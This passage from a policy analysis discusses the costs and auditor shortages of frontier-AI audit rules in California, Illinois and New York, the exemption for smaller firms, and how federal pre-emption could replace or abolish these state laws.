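Cost is the weakest objection to audits for the largest developers, though it is the one companies raise most readily. California's revenue threshold is $500 million, so a hypothetical $5 million audit would take at most 1% of a covered company's revenue. Staff time is a more serious concern, because the engineers who can answer an auditor's questions are often the ones repairing safeguards. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports instead of a separate assessment for every release, partly because METR and others have argued that deadlines just before a launch encourage rushed work.

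Smaller firms face little risk of penalties under SB 53. A company below the revenue threshold that trains a large enough model must publish basic facts about it and report critical incidents, but the law's penalty clause covers only large developers. This exemption may be too generous, because a new company with billions of dollars in investment but no sales would not count as large, even if it had one of the most capable models in the world.

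The shortage of auditors is harder to answer. Tech Jacks Solutions notes that the market can't yet supply auditors on the scale Illinois needs, and the few experienced evaluators are already busy at the leading companies. Illinois has allowed nearly 18 months between signing the law and the first audits, and guaranteed demand will attract new firms. Some of them will do poor work, as New York's experience with hiring software suggests. The first audits could cover factual matters that need less specialised skill, and leave judgments about dangerous abilities to the few teams that can make them.

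### The federal choice

Congress could override all of the state laws. On 20 March 2026 the White House recommended legislation that would do this, and Gallagher points out that the White House proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent checks or minimum standards in their place. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The administration has since relied on the voluntary accord it signed with six companies in September.

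Bills on frontier AI are also pending in Congress, including the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Goyal and colleagues note that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier developers. Companies have a fair argument for a single national law, since three states with different deadlines and registers create extra work without improving safety. The states copied much of each other's wording, however, which reduces that work. SB 53 also lets California accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

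The content of any federal replacement for the state laws therefore matters more than whether there is one. A federal law with independent audits and real penalties would improve on all three state laws. Pre-emption without a replacement would abolish the Illinois audits before the first one took place. California's lawsuit might survive, depending on how the pre-emption is worded, because it relies on laws that apply to any business.

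These laws do better than voluntary frameworks on the third and fourth questions, because the duties to publish, report and tell the truth carry penalties and no company can repeal them. The most important duty is to follow a framework, but the developer writes that framework and decides how demanding it is. On the second question, California and New York require no outside check, and the Illinois audits are still a year away. The EU has the strongest powers on paper. The sixth question remains open for all of these laws. The best early evidence would be a developer changing a model or a release because a regulator or a required audit had found a breach.
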